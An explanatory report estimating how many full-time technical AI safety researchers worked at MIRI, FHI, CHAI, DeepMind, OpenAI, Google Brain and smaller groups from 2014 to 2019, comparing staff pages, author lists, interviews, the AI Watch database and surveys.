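At the end of 2014, MIRI's research team was Eliezer Yudkowsky, Benya Fallenstein and Nate Soares, according to Malo Bourgon's *2015 in review* (2016). Four research fellows joined in 2015: Patrick LaVictoire in March, Jessica Taylor in August, Andrew Critch in September and Scott Garrabrant in December. Soares became executive director that year, which Bourgon describes as a move to a non-research role, so the team ended the year with six people. But Soares kept co-writing technical papers, and the high figure includes him from 2015 onwards.

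A count based on MIRI's announcements would have given seven fellows that December. MIRI's *Final fundraiser day* (2015), posted on 31 August, said that former Google engineer Mihály Bárász would join in the autumn, but a note added in December says he had postponed until 2016. MIRI doesn't name him among its hires for 2016 or 2017.

The figure for 2016 is the most reliable in the table. MIRI hired one researcher that year, Ryan Carey, on a fixed term of one to two years, which brought the total to seven. MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017) gives the same total for the following March, and Farquhar's figure was also seven.

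MIRI's staff changed much more in 2017. MIRI (2017) announced two new fellows from Google in March, Sam Eisenstat and Marcello Herreshoff. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) adds Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Jesse Liptrap and Nick Tarleton. With the seven already there, that would make 13. However, the researchers on MIRI's machine learning agenda left during the year for other projects. MIRI doesn't say who they were, but its review of 2016 connects three people with that agenda: Carey, LaVictoire and Taylor, who led it. If all three left, ten remained. MIRI's review of 2017 mentions Eisenstat but not Herreshoff, so he may have left too, which would leave nine.

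MIRI's later totals imply 11 for the end of 2017. The extra person could be Soares, or one of the three may have stayed. In December 2017, MIRI also wrote that ten hires would roughly double its research staff, which fits any number from 9 to 11.

In 2018 MIRI hired Buck Shlegeris, Ben Weinstein-Raun and Edward Kmett. On 26 November it reported a gain of two research staff, which may or may not include Kmett, whose hiring it formally announced two days later. The total was therefore 13 or 14. Kmett is also a doubtful case under the core rule because MIRI described his project as improving highly reliable programming languages, which might one day help with AI safety but is a research subject in its own right. The low figure leaves him out.

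The new names in 2019 were Evan Hubinger, Jeremy Schlatter and Rafe Kennedy. MIRI's total of 20 included Seraphina Nix, who was not due to start until February 2020, leaving 19. Both the low and the high figure include one person on a six-month trial, because the core count depends on what people were working on, regardless of their contracts. The low figure of 17 excludes Soares and Kmett.

The next table compares the people MIRI named in these posts with the totals it gave or implied, assuming that nobody left except those already mentioned.

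| End of year | Researchers named | MIRI's own total |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 3 | 3 |
| 2015 | 6 | 6 |
| 2016 | 7 | 7 |
| 2017 | 9–10 | 11 |
| 2018 | 12–13 | 13–14 |
| 2019 | 15–16 | 19 |

The two columns match exactly until 2016. By the end of 2019, the list of names is missing three or four people, and Soares can account for only one of them. If anyone else left in 2018 or 2019, more are missing.

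### Engineers, associates and support staff

Everyone MIRI hired for research before 2017 was a research fellow or an assistant fellow. MIRI (2017) then announced its first engineers, Liptrap and Tarleton, and said it wanted about ten more research staff over two years, mostly software engineers. From then on, its totals combine fellows and engineers as "research staff". Several later recruits came from programming jobs, but MIRI gives few job titles, so the two groups can't be counted separately after 2017. This doesn't affect the core count, which includes engineers who build and run safety experiments. But a list of research fellows covers the whole team in 2016 and perhaps half of it in 2019, so comparing such lists over time would understate the team's growth.

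MIRI's research associates belong in the wide count. Before 2015 they were mostly unpaid collaborators. In 2015 MIRI began paying them to spend what Bourgon called significant amounts of time on its projects while they worked at other institutions. Six remained at the end of that year, after Garrabrant moved to a full-time post: Stuart Armstrong, Benson-Tilsen, Demski, Vanessa Kosoy, Ramana Kumar and Kaj Sotala. Armstrong's main employer was FHI, so he belongs in FHI's count.

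Two of these associates, Demski and Benson-Tilsen, were among the six researchers MIRI hired in 2017. Hiring them raised the core count by two, though both had already been working on the subject for years. The count probably also misses people who left MIRI that year and kept working on AI safety somewhere without a staff list.

The wide count also includes interns. MIRI had three in 2015. In 2018 it had six over the summer and expected a seventh in the autumn. Only the seventh could have been there on 31 December.

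Support staff made up a large part of MIRI. In September 2018 it named five people in operations, including Jimmy Rintjema, whom it regarded as full-time staff although he lived in Canada and was not formally an employee. Near the end of 2019 Bourgon, by then the chief operating officer, put the whole staff at 30. Subtracting 19 researchers leaves 11 others, more than a third of the total. That share is below the half that Wiblin thought typical of research organisations, but still large enough to distort a count based on total staff.

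MIRI's spending per researcher rose from about $247,000 in 2016 to about $316,000 in 2019, when it spent around $6 million in total. Dividing the 2019 total by the 2016 figure would give an estimate of 24 researchers, five more than it had.

MIRI's 2018 spending offers a rough check on its reported staff count for that year. MIRI had earlier planned to grow to a budget of $3 million to $4 million a year and then stay at 13 to 17 research staff. In 2018 it spent about $3.5 million and reported 13 or 14 research staff, which is consistent with that plan.

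### Did MIRI have many more people than its team page showed?

Gavin Leech's 2020 count of the field put MIRI at 40 people. In a later discussion, a commenter objected that MIRI's research staff page listed only 9. Leech replied that well-connected people had told him MIRI had a lot more people than its team page showed, and that he had then counted them by hand. He added that Hubinger had not objected when someone suggested a figure between 20 and 50.

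Leech was probably right about the page and wrong about the number. If MIRI had 30 staff in all, including office managers and fundraisers, it can't have had 40 researchers. He could have reached 40 by adding interns, contractors and research associates to the 30, but that would be a wide count. MIRI's own figure of 19 is just below the bottom of the range that Hubinger let pass. (A listener's failure to object is weak evidence in any case, especially if he had been asked to keep quiet about such things.)

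The 9 is not a good estimate for 2019 either, because the exchange came about two years after Leech's count, and he thought both MIRI and FHI had declined somewhat since then. Nobody in the discussion said how many people the page had listed in 2019. The best measure of how many people outsiders could have missed is the three or four whom MIRI counted in its total but didn't name in its posts.

MIRI's growing secrecy may have increased the difference. It had increasingly withheld its results since early 2017, and in November 2018 it said it would publish nothing from its newer research directions unless it specifically decided to. The policy covered results, not staff, but outsiders often learn who works where from the names on papers. There is almost no public record of an engineer who works on an unpublished project and isn't on the team page. This was hardly a problem before 2017, because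 MIRI published most of its work and had fewer than ten researchers.

Counting from a team page can also give too high a number. A later version of MIRI's page includes Katja Grace, who does forecasting for AI Impacts, and two research associates, Armstrong and Kosoy, with main jobs elsewhere. The page lists the associates under a separate heading, but counting everyone with "research" in their job title would include all three.

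The figures for 2018 and 2019 therefore use MIRI's totals rather than its lists of names. MIRI gave these totals in appeals to donors, so it had a reason to make its growth look good. But it also reported missing its target of ten new researchers in two years, with eight hired and a ninth on the way, which makes it less likely that it exaggerated.

### FHI

FHI grew from 5 people to 16 between 2011 and 2015, but at most three of the 16 seem to have done technical AI safety research. The staff also included philosophers, policy researchers and administrators, and most of the institute's research was on what it called macrostrategy, meaning how present actions affect the long-term future of humanity.

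Stuart Armstrong is the one clear case in 2014. He co-wrote that year's technical report on corrigibility, the problem of designing AI systems that don't resist correction or being switched off, but he also spent time on a model of arms races in AI development. The high figures for 2014 and 2015 allow for Eric Drexler and Owain Evans, who were both doing technical work at FHI by 2016. The low figure for 2016 leaves out Drexler because his writing on how advanced AI might develop is partly technical and partly strategic.

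FHI was recruiting, but not mainly for technical work. Conn (2015) reported on 8 December that FHI was advertising four postdoctoral posts. The first post listed was in AI strategy, and applicants could come from computer science, mathematics, economics, technology policy or philosophy. Nobody hired through that advertisement could have started by 31 December 2015. One later recruit, Miles Brundage, appears in FHI's *Annual Review 2016* as a policy research fellow, so he is not in the core count.

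A year-end count of the two or three researchers remaining at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) understates its technical research in 2016, because it leaves out Jan Leike. FHI lists him as a research associate and describes two of his technical papers that were presented at a leading AI conference that year, one of which won a prize for the best student paper. He had joined DeepMind by 23 December, when MIRI (2016) sent out its newsletter.

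The best evidence for 2018 is the author lists on FHI's technical papers. Armstrong and Evans each wrote at least one. Sören Mindermann and Sebastian Schulze were co-authors, but authorship doesn't show whether they were staff, students or visitors. Mindermann also co-wrote a paper at CHAI that year, so counting each group's authors separately would count him twice. Including all four and Drexler gives a high figure of five.

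No dated list of technical staff turned up for 2017 or 2019. The 2017 range repeats the one for 2018. The high figure for 2019 adds two people to allow for FHI's research scholars, junior researchers who chose their own topics. Leech had put FHI at 34 people in AI safety, including those in strategy and policy. He later said he thought he had included the scholars because he expected their programme to grow, which it didn't. The commenter who challenged him found 59 people at FHI about two years later, 4 of them in the AI safety research group.

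The share of FHI's staff who were technical researchers fell from 19% (3 of 16) to 7% (4 of 59). If it had stayed at 19%, FHI would have had 11 technical researchers instead of 4. Most of FHI's growth was in other subjects, so the growth rate of its whole staff would greatly overstate growth in technical research.

### CHAI

CHAI opened in August 2016, so it has no figures for 2014 or 2015. Russell and the few students already working on AI safety with him would belong in the table's academic row for those years, though most of the students probably can't be identified.

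The core count includes PhD students at CHAI whose theses are mainly about AI safety. Interns are in the wide count only, even those who stayed on after the summer. Professors are harder to classify. Russell directed the centre and wrote about AI safety, but he also taught and worked on other parts of AI, so only the high figure includes him. Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, who ran their own robotics groups, are in the wide count.

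Very few people qualify under these rules at the end of 2016. The PhD student Dylan Hadfield-Menell had just written *The Off-Switch Game* with Abbeel, Dragan and Russell, a paper about whether an AI system would let a person switch it off. Of the four, only Hadfield-Menell clearly qualifies. The high figure of 4 also includes Russell and allows for two students whose names are missing.

Filan's figure for the Berkeley branch in 2018 is 8 to 11, but the true number on 31 December could be a little outside that range. It is also unclear whether some of the students should count as working on AI safety. CHAI's papers that year included one on reconstructing a machine learning model from explanations of its decisions, and another on software that helps a person steer a vehicle without being given the destination. Both have some bearing on AI safety, but a student could write either as part of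 an ordinary machine learning thesis.

The figure for 2017 is halfway between those for 2016 and 2018. The low figure for 2019 is based on no growth at CHAI, and the high figure on growth at the same rate as in the previous two years, about three or four people a year. Leech's figure for 2020 was 41, including PhD students. About two years later, the commenter found 24 people, including all staff, visiting fellows and assistants. Leech may have included students who worked mainly for the affiliated professors. If 24 is even roughly right for the later date, CHAI is unlikely to have had more than about 15 core researchers in 2019.

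### Ought, grant-holders and independent researchers

Ought was a non-profit that studied how to answer hard questions reliably by dividing them into small tasks. The *Timeline of AI safety* gives 2018 as the launch year of Ought, the Median Group and the Stanford Center for AI Safety. I found no dated staff list for any of the three. Ought must have had at least one researcher, and a new non-profit of this kind would rarely have more than five. The totals for 2018 and 2019 could therefore each include 1 to 5 people for Ought, labelled as a guess.

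For grant-holders, Bourgon gives details of three FLI grants that MIRI administered:

- $250,000 over three years for MIRI's own mathematical research, which went towards the salaries of people already in the MIRI row;
- $49,310 for AI Impacts, which did forecasting;
- $36,750 for Ramana Kumar to study how a computer proof system can reason about itself.

Of the three grants, only Kumar's paid a technical researcher outside MIRI's staff. If a full-time year cost $100,000 to $150,000, his grant would have covered three or four months of work, and he was already on MIRI's list of paid associates. So the grants added nobody to the core count. They may not be typical, because grants to universities more often pay for students and postdocs, who would have worked on the subject full-time.

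Lists of awards can overstate the number of researchers, because some funded posts were never filled. A centre at Berkeley awarded $75,000 for a project on corrigibility by MIRI, Russell and a new postdoc, but MIRI explained in a footnote that it couldn't fill the post in time and the project was cancelled.

The range of 0 to 12 for 2016 is based on Farquhar's estimate of academic spending, which would have paid for 8 to 12 full-time equivalents. The low figure is 0 because the money could all have gone to professors who spent a day or two a week on the subject, though some students and postdocs must have worked on it full-time. His estimate may also include CHAI, in which case adding the two rows counts a few people twice. The upper limit for 2017 is lower, in line with his spending schedule for the FLI grants. The figure for 2014 is zero because Farquhar recorded no academic spending on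 technical work that year. The zero for 2015 is less certain. He assumed that FLI's grantees spent nothing that year, but Bourgon reported that MIRI received $166,943 from FLI in 2015, so some universities may also have had money to spend by then.

In May and June 2016, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) ran a 22-day series of talks and workshops in Berkeley. According to FHI, more than fifty people from 25 institutions came, with about fifteen at any given talk. MIRI's own research team had only six people at the time, and most of the other attendees had jobs in universities and companies. The attendance gives some idea of how many other people were interested in AI safety, but it doesn't show how much of their working week they spent on it.

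Independent researchers are the hardest to find because they have no employer to list them. There is a record of Rafe Kennedy, who did independent research on existential risk at the Effective Altruism Hotel in Blackpool, England, before MIRI hired him in 2019. The hotel gave people free or cheap accommodation while they worked on such projects. It isn't clear how much of Kennedy's research there was technical.

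The number of people trying to enter the field was rising. MIRI helped run a summer programme that had 50 applications for 20 places in 2017 and more than 170 for 30 places in 2018. By September 2018, MIRI had also made two grants for skilled people to retrain for three to six months. The core count excludes the grant recipients because they were still in training, but a few unsuccessful applicants and former participants probably carried on by themselves.

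By 2019 more independent researchers could work on safety full-time, because the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supported individuals as well as organisations, had begun making grants more often. The count in the independent row was therefore probably close to zero in 2014 and at least several by 2019. The fund's grant announcements would be the best place to find their names. AI Watch may already list some of them, since its contributors take start and end dates from blog posts and LinkedIn as well as archived team pages.

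## The safety teams at DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain

DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain together had 4 to 8 full-time technical safety researchers at the end of 2016 and 12 to 31 at the end of 2019. The 2019 range is wide because it is based mostly on author lists and a description of OpenAI's teams with almost no numbers.

| Company | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
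| DeepMind | 0 | 0–2 | 3–4 | 4–7 | 5–11 | 6–15* |
| OpenAI | – | 0 | 1–2 | 3–5 | 6–10 | 6–14* |
| Google Brain | 0 | 0–1 | 0–2 | 0–2 | 0–2 | 0–2* |
| All three | 0 | 0–3 | 4–8 | 7–14 | 11–23 | 12–31* |

Each cell gives the low and high core count on 31 December, and an asterisk marks a guess, as in the table for the non-profits. The zeros for 2014 follow from Farquhar's spending estimates. Those estimates also imply about two company researchers in 2015, though nobody has named them.

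### Substitutes for a staff list

None of the companies published a dated list of its safety staff. The best substitute is a number from someone on the team, but relying on a single answer can put the count off by a factor of two. In a July 2017 interview with Wiblin, Amodei described a safety team of two with a third on the way, then later said that "three or four people" were actively doing technical safety work. The second figure probably includes the newcomer and perhaps a colleague from another team.

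Interviews can also be recorded months before they are published. Wiblin and Harris (2018) published *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* in March 2018, but they probably recorded it in the second half of 2017, because Wiblin mentions having interviewed Amodei a few months earlier. Leike's remark that DeepMind didn't have "that many people yet" working on safety is therefore evidence about the size of the team in 2017.

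Author lists of safety papers come second. They give names and a date, but they don't show whether an author worked on safety full-time.

Job announcements and career profiles are the least reliable sources. They usually show when someone joined but less often when they left, and a profile updated later can lead to a researcher being counted at the wrong organization. CHAI's *Rohin Shah* describes him as a research scientist at Google DeepMind, but he was a PhD student until 2020, so he belongs in CHAI's row for 2019.

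News reports can also mix up ethics teams and technical safety teams. In October 2017 DeepMind announced an AI ethics unit with eight staff and plans to triple in a year, according to SiliconANGLE's *Following health data controversy, Google's DeepMind forms AI ethics unit* (2017). The unit probably had more people than DeepMind had working on technical safety at the time. Its two heads came from public policy and technology consulting, and its work was not technical safety research, so the core count excludes it.

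### Counting the authors of one paper

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained AI systems without giving them a written goal. A person watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the clip in each pair that showed better behaviour. A neural network learned from these choices to predict what the person wanted, and a second system learned to act in ways that scored well on the prediction. The method taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of human feedback. The paper is clearly a technical safety paper, and it has six authors from two companies.

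| Author | Employer | Mainly worked on safety in mid-2017? |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI | Yes |
| Dario Amodei | OpenAI | Yes |
| Jan Leike | DeepMind | Yes |
| Miljan Martic | DeepMind | Probably |
| Tom Brown | OpenAI | Probably not |
| Shane Legg | DeepMind | No |

The paper gives only a private email address for Brown. Amodei placed him at OpenAI but didn't include him in the safety team. Legg co-founded DeepMind and had to help run it. Martic was probably a member because he also worked on a DeepMind safety paper the next year, but two papers don't prove that safety was his main job.

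The author list gives six people and the core rule gives three or four, so counting authors overstates the number by 50% to 100%. The list also omits Victoria Krakovna and Pedro Ortega, who had been in DeepMind's safety group since 2016. For DeepMind alone, the two errors nearly cancel, but only by coincidence, since the paper has three DeepMind authors and the company had about four or five safety researchers.

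Adding more papers finds some of the missing people but brings in more who don't belong. The reference list of *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2023) gives the author names for two 2018 papers that continued this work. Borja Ibarz, Leike, Tobias Pohlen, Geoffrey Irving, Legg and Amodei wrote one on Atari games. Leike, David Krueger, Tom Everitt, Martic, Vishal Maini and Legg wrote the other, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. The three papers list 18 names but only 12 different people. Six of the 12 very probably worked mainly on safety at one of the companies: Christiano, Amodei, Leike, Irving, Martic and Everitt. Ibarz, Pohlen and Maini are doubtful. Legg and Brown don't count, for the reasons already given, and neither does Krueger, who was a PhD student in Montreal. Adding up the authors paper by paper would therefore give 18 instead of 6 to 9.

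Counting people from author lists can also put one person in two rows, as with Mindermann at FHI and CHAI. Christiano and Amodei wrote another paper in 2018 with Buck Shlegeris, who is already in MIRI's count for that year, so adding him from that paper would count him twice.

The method works only because there were few enough papers to check each author individually. Christiano said in 2018 that perhaps a few papers at each big machine learning conference aimed explicitly at getting AI to do what people want, up from none or one.

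A count based on names on papers is most likely to miss engineers. Leike said that DeepMind had research engineers who worked with the researchers on implementation, which left the researchers more time for conceptual questions. In 2018 OpenAI's safety team was also looking for a general software engineer, with no machine learning experience required, for tasks such as building a website to collect human feedback. Someone in that job would belong in the core count if the work was mainly for safety experiments, but might never be named on a paper.

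### DeepMind

DeepMind's first identifiable full-time safety researchers were Krakovna, Leike and Ortega, all hired in 2016. Business Insider India named all three on 25 November 2016 in *DeepMind has hired AI safety experts to protect us from dangerous machines*, but couldn't establish when the safety group had started. Leike later said that DeepMind was still building up a very small team when he applied. All three of the company's founders interviewed him.

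These three make up the low figure for 2016. The high figure adds Laurent Orseau, who was at DeepMind by 2016 according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *FHI Annual Review 2016*. He wrote about safety but also about other parts of AI theory. The resulting range of 3 to 4 matches Farquhar's, though he measured FTEs and may have counted different people.

It is less clear who led the team. Legg was the most senior person regularly involved, and he is listed last on several of the papers, as senior researchers often are. He probably oversaw the work without doing it full-time, so he is only in the wide count.

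The low figure for 2017 is four, with Martic added. The high figure is seven, which also includes Orseau and allows for two engineers whose names are missing.

*New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (Vika 2018) announced the team's blog, whose first post was by Ortega and Maini. The low figure for 2018 is five, which is the four people from 2017 plus Everitt, who had already written a paper with Krakovna, Orseau and Legg. Adding Orseau, Maini, Ibarz, Pohlen and the two unnamed engineers gives a high figure of 11. Maini's inclusion is doubtful because helping to write a blog post and a research agenda doesn't show that he was a full-time researcher.

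SoerenMind's count for September 2018 provides a loose check. It leaves 20 to 23 people outside MIRI, OpenAI and CHAI. The table lists 5 to 13 people at DeepMind and Google Brain, so 7 to 18 would be at FHI, other universities and smaller groups. The upper part of that range seems too high, given how few full-time people can be identified there. DeepMind's true number in 2018 was therefore probably nearer 11 than 5.

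The figure for 2019 is largely a guess. The low figure adds one person, Irving, who probably arrived that year. The high figure adds four to the previous year's 11, the same increase as from 2017 to 2018.

### OpenAI

OpenAI had no known safety researcher when it started in December 2015. Amodei joined the next summer and led its safety work from early on. TWIML AI's *AI Robustness and Safety with Dario Amodei* (2017) gives his title as team lead for safety research. He told Wiblin that he mainly worked on safety, so he counts in full for 2016. Whether to count Christiano that year is doubtful, because it is unclear whether he was still an intern in December.

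Amodei said in July 2017 that most of his colleagues thought safety issues were worth considering, but that many doubted whether anyone could do useful work on them yet. The count here includes only people who worked on safety full-time, so it excludes colleagues who were only sympathetic to that work.

The low figure of three for the end of 2017 counts Amodei, Christiano and the third recruit. In 2018, about four months after joining OpenAI, Ziegler told Wiblin and Harris that the team had about six people. The high figure of five subtracts him and assumes that nobody left between the end of 2017 and that conversation.

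Ziegler's six is the low figure for 2018. The high figure adds the couple of people he expected to join soon and two more for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. Chris Olah, who worked on interpretability at Google Brain in 2017, probably moved to OpenAI around this time.

By the spring of 2020 the single team had become several. Danny Hernandez described them in Koehler, Wiblin and Harris (2020), in *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress*:

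- Reflection, led by Christiano, worked on training AI systems with human feedback and keeping them in line with what people want.
- Clarity worked on interpretability, and had just released pictures of what individual neurons respond to in several well-known models.
- A third team studied safe exploration, or how a system can learn by trial and error without doing damage on the way.
- Foresight, Hernandez's own team, measured trends in machine learning, such as how performance improves as models get bigger.

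OpenAI regarded all four as safety teams, but the core count leaves out Foresight because it forecast AI progress rather than trying to make AI do what people intend. Its work was technical and rigorous, and Hernandez hoped it would inform researchers and policymakers. Hernandez, who had come from data science, said that the team also had three physicists, so including it would add at least four people.

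He gave no sizes for the other three. Reflection's size can be estimated from another author list. Nine people wrote OpenAI's 2020 paper on training a model to summarise text using human feedback. Excluding Amodei, who by then probably spent most of his time managing other research, and Alec Radford, who worked mainly on language models, leaves seven. The high figure for 2019 is 14, which adds an assumed four people for Clarity and three for safe exploration. The low figure is six, which is the eight people Ziegler's account implies for late 2018 minus Amodei and Irving. It is almost certainly too low, because it includes no other recruits from a year when OpenAI was splitting its safety work into separate teams.

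### Google Brain and the robustness researchers

Google Brain had people interested in safety but, as far as these sources show, no safety team. Amodei, who worked there before OpenAI, described it as more decentralised, with a wider set of topics. It still contributed considerably to the early field through the 2016 agenda *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Amodei and Olah wrote with Dan Mané, another Google employee, and three researchers from elsewhere. When Wiblin asked which companies thought about safety, Amodei named only one person at Google Brain, Olah.

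The low figure is zero throughout because there is no evidence that anyone at Google Brain worked mainly on the risks of advanced AI. The high figure of two for 2016 and 2017 includes Olah and Mané. For 2018 it includes Catherine Olsson, who had moved from OpenAI to Ian Goodfellow's group studying adversarial examples, and one other person. An adversarial example is an input altered to make a system give a wrong answer, such as a photo with tiny changes to its pixels.

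It is hard to decide whether work like this counts as technical AI safety. Olsson thought it very unlikely that anyone would attack a real system by changing every pixel slightly, but she saw the problem as good practice for making sure that more powerful systems learn what people want them to. Many others working on it were presumably interested only in image recognition or computer security. Olsson also warned that AI safety was "definitely not one field", and was at most a community of people who liked the phrase.

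DeepMind's safety researchers are also hard to count. Pushmeet Kohli, who led a team there on robust and reliable AI, told 80,000 Hours that this work was like making sure a bridge stays up, which is part of designing any bridge. In *Kohli episode discussion in 80K's Christiano interview*, Bensinger quotes Wiblin's summary that Kohli thought everyone in machine learning had to pay some attention to these issues, which blurred the line between safety research and the rest. Kohli may well be right about how to build good systems, but a headcount based on his view would include a small fraction of every machine learning researcher's time and would no longer measure what people wanted to know.

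The core count therefore treats interpretability and robustness researchers in the same way:

| Position | Where they count |
|---|---|
| On a company's technical safety team | Low and high figures |
| On another team, but with a known interest in the long-term risks | High figure only |
| On another team, with no known interest in those risks | Wide count at most |

This puts OpenAI's Clarity team in the core count, Olah and Olsson in Google Brain's high figure, and Kohli's team in the wide count. The core count excludes Kohli's team because robustness was a large and popular subject, and Olsson spoke of very many researchers working on adversarial examples alone. Counting all robustness researchers would make the field look much bigger without adding many people who were trying to reduce the risk of a catastrophe. There is a fair case for including the team, since DeepMind's own safety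 blog listed robustness as one of the three areas of technical AI safety, beside specification (giving a system the right goal) and assurance (monitoring and controlling it). By that definition, Kohli's team belongs in the core, and DeepMind's row is too low in 2018 and 2019.

### Moves into the companies

When a safety researcher changes employer, one row gains a person and another loses one, so the total stays the same. Farquhar didn't name the researchers who changed employers in 2016, and the traceable cases are more mixed.

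| Researcher | Move | Effect on the year-end total |
|---|---|---|
| Leike | University in Australia to FHI to DeepMind, 2016 | Probably +1 |
| Krakovna | Harvard to DeepMind, 2016 | Probably +1 |
| Amodei | Google Brain to OpenAI, 2016 | 0 or +1 |
| Irving | Google Brain to OpenAI, probably 2017 | Probably +1 |
| Ziegler | Stanford to OpenAI, 2018 | +1 |
| Olsson | OpenAI to Google Brain, by 2018 | 0 or +1 |
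| Irving | OpenAI to DeepMind, probably 2019 | 0 |

Leike is the clearest example of someone moving from Oxford to a company, but his roughly six months as a postdoc at FHI didn't include a 31 December, so his departure didn't lower FHI's count. His move therefore adds one to the total, unless his PhD research in Australia already counted as AI safety. Krakovna co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) as a student, but FLI organised events and made grants, so she wasn't in a technical row before DeepMind. FLI's *Victoria Krakovna* describes how those events drew her thesis towards machine learning.

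Irving's dates are partly guesswork. According to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute recruits Google DeepMind researcher* (2024), he worked at Google Brain, spent two years at OpenAI and then went to DeepMind. If he was the third safety researcher Amodei was expecting in the summer of 2017, he would have left OpenAI around the summer of 2019. At Google he had worked on using neural networks to prove theorems, so his move to OpenAI probably added one person to the total and his move to DeepMind left it unchanged.

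None of the company researchers named here came from MIRI's staff, although Leike had written a paper with MIRI's Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein. The moves Farquhar had in mind may therefore have involved people who collaborated with the non-profits or worked there part-time. Most of the traceable recruits came from universities or other companies, and most were new to full-time safety work, so most of the growth in the company rows added to the total number of full-time safety researchers.

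Second affiliations cause double counting more often than moves do. Leike was still a research associate at FHI when Wiblin interviewed him. *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems* (Bergal, 2019) lists Christiano as a member of OpenAI's safety team, a research associate at FHI and a board member at Ought. A count that included FHI's associates would add both men to a group that had at most five technical researchers in 2018. This report counts each of them once, at the company that employed him.

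## Wider counts from databases, surveys and adjacent academics

SoerenMind counted about 50 full-time technical researchers as of September 2018. Other lists of AI safety people from around then have between 94 and 778 names, and Gavin Leech argued in 2020 that ordinary academics were contributing about as much as the whole self-identified field. These larger numbers mostly don't conflict with the staff lists, because they include students, part-timers, office staff, strategy researchers and people who had left.

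Only two of these sources help much with the core count. A list of people who posted on a specialist forum suggests there were at least about 37 full-time researchers at the end of 2019, and a count of people who wrote safety papers that year suggests about 55 to 83. The AI Watch database is good for finding names but not for yearly totals. Surveys and Leech's model of academic research are almost no help with the core count.

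### AI Watch

Issa Rice began building AI Watch on 23 October 2017, with funding from Vipul Naik. The database records people, organisations and positions (one person's role at one organisation). Leech gave its raw total as 778 in 2020, but warned that this included many inactive people and many who worked on existential risk in general. Its last big update had been in 2018. If SoerenMind's estimate of 50 full-time technical researchers was about right, they accounted for only about one in 16 of the names.

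Rice had no firm rules about whom to include. He looked for public output on AI safety that was new, or at least an original summary. A paper qualified, and so could a flowchart, a Facebook post or a substantial comment on someone else's blog. He also noticed whose names kept coming up in discussions and on lists of workshop participants. He thought a couple of blog posts was a fairly low bar and worried that it would dilute the list, though he didn't think it had yet.

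For companies trying to build AGI and institutes that studied several global risks, he tried to include only the people who worked on AI safety, but he included everyone if he couldn't tell who they were. At FHI in 2015, that would have meant including 16 people, of whom at most three were technical researchers. He also included office managers at AI safety organisations, although he wouldn't have included someone who did the same job elsewhere, and he wasn't sure that this was right.

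| Rule or gap | Effect on a yearly core count |
|---|---|
| A few blog posts can be enough | Too high |
| Rice added office staff | Too high |
| Rice added everyone where he couldn't pick out the safety researchers | Too high |
| Many independent researchers are missing | Too low |
| Many former employees are missing | Too low, mostly in the early years |
| Many positions have no start date | Nobody can assign them to a year |
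| Many positions have no end date | Too high in later years, if they count as current |

Leaving out former employees would distort growth as well as the totals. Three of MIRI's seven researchers at the end of 2016 probably left during 2017. Someone who worked backwards from the start dates on the team page at the end of 2017 would find only four people for 2016, so MIRI would seem to have more than doubled in a year. Contributors can avoid this mistake if archived copies of the team page survive. AI Watch's instructions include searching for the page's earlier addresses if an organisation has moved it.

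The site has code for a table of positions by starting and ending year, which is almost exactly the data needed for a yearly count. But according to a note above the table, most positions have no dates and the table will only be useful in the future. The database therefore has no usable total for any year from 2014 to 2019.

Even the dates that contributors entered need checking, because some start dates seem to be the date of the archived page on which a person first appears. The treasurer of Palisade Research, for example, has a start date of 1 November 2023, the same date as the archived page. A researcher who joined in November 2017 but first appeared on a page archived in February 2018 would be missing from the count for 2017. Dates accurate only to the year are less of a problem, since a count on 31 December doesn't depend on the month.

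Counting positions can also count the same person more than once. AI Watch lists Andrew Critch twice as chief executive of Encultured AI, part-time from December 2021 and full-time from March 2022, with no end date for either position. It comes with database queries for finding such cases. One finds people with more than one open position at the same organisation, and another finds people at the same organisation who share a surname, which catches "Alex Ray" and "Alexander Ray".

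Mistakes about a person's research subject are harder to find automatically. The database labels eight people at Theiss Research as working on AI safety. Going by the dates in their entries, four of them were there at the end of 2018. One was a physicist who led research on imaging for military, police and airport security, and nothing in the other three entries suggests AI safety either. Contributors reviewed these entries in 2024, so the four were probably not among Leech's 778, but a 2018 total calculated from today's data would include them. In a field of about 55 people, these four wrong names would be an error of 7%.

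The database is more useful as a list of people to look up. It includes, for instance, G Gordon Worley III, who became research director of the Phenomenological AI Safety Research Institute in August 2018. The staff lists of larger groups miss researchers like him. But his entry doesn't show whether he worked full-time, so he could raise only the high figure for independent researchers in 2018 and 2019.

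Checking people individually usually shortens a list. After readers questioned the figures in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, McAleese removed two organisations that seemed to have no full-time researchers and cut the figure for Epoch, a group that studies trends in AI, from 10 to 4. A commenter also pointed out that one of the five people at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre was already counted at another Cambridge centre. But repeating Hilton's correction of AI Watch for 2014 to 2019 would require knowing who was at each organisation in each year, and the database mostly lacks that information.

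### Surveys and membership lists

Many AI safety researchers belonged to effective altruism, a movement of people who try to find the most effective ways of doing good, so one way to estimate their number starts with the movement's own survey. In the 2019 Effective Altruism Survey, about 900 people said they were highly engaged. Analysts can estimate the response rate by checking how many people answered from a group of known size, such as the staff of the Centre for Effective Altruism. An estimated rate of 40% implies about 2,300 highly engaged people. The true number may be higher, because employees of a central organisation are probably more likely than other members to answer its survey.

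We can infer very little about AI safety from the survey. If 50 technical researchers were all highly engaged, they would be about 2% of the 2,300, and about 20 of them would have answered. By chance, that number could easily have been 13 or 27, which would give estimates of 33 or 68. These estimates assume that the response rate is exactly right and that the survey perfectly identifies full-time technical researchers. A question about which cause people work on would not single them out, because strategy researchers, fundraisers and students could all truthfully give the same answer. The survey would also miss researchers who had nothing to do with the movement. A survey of LessWrong readers would have the same problems, and many readers of a forum have no job connected with its subject.

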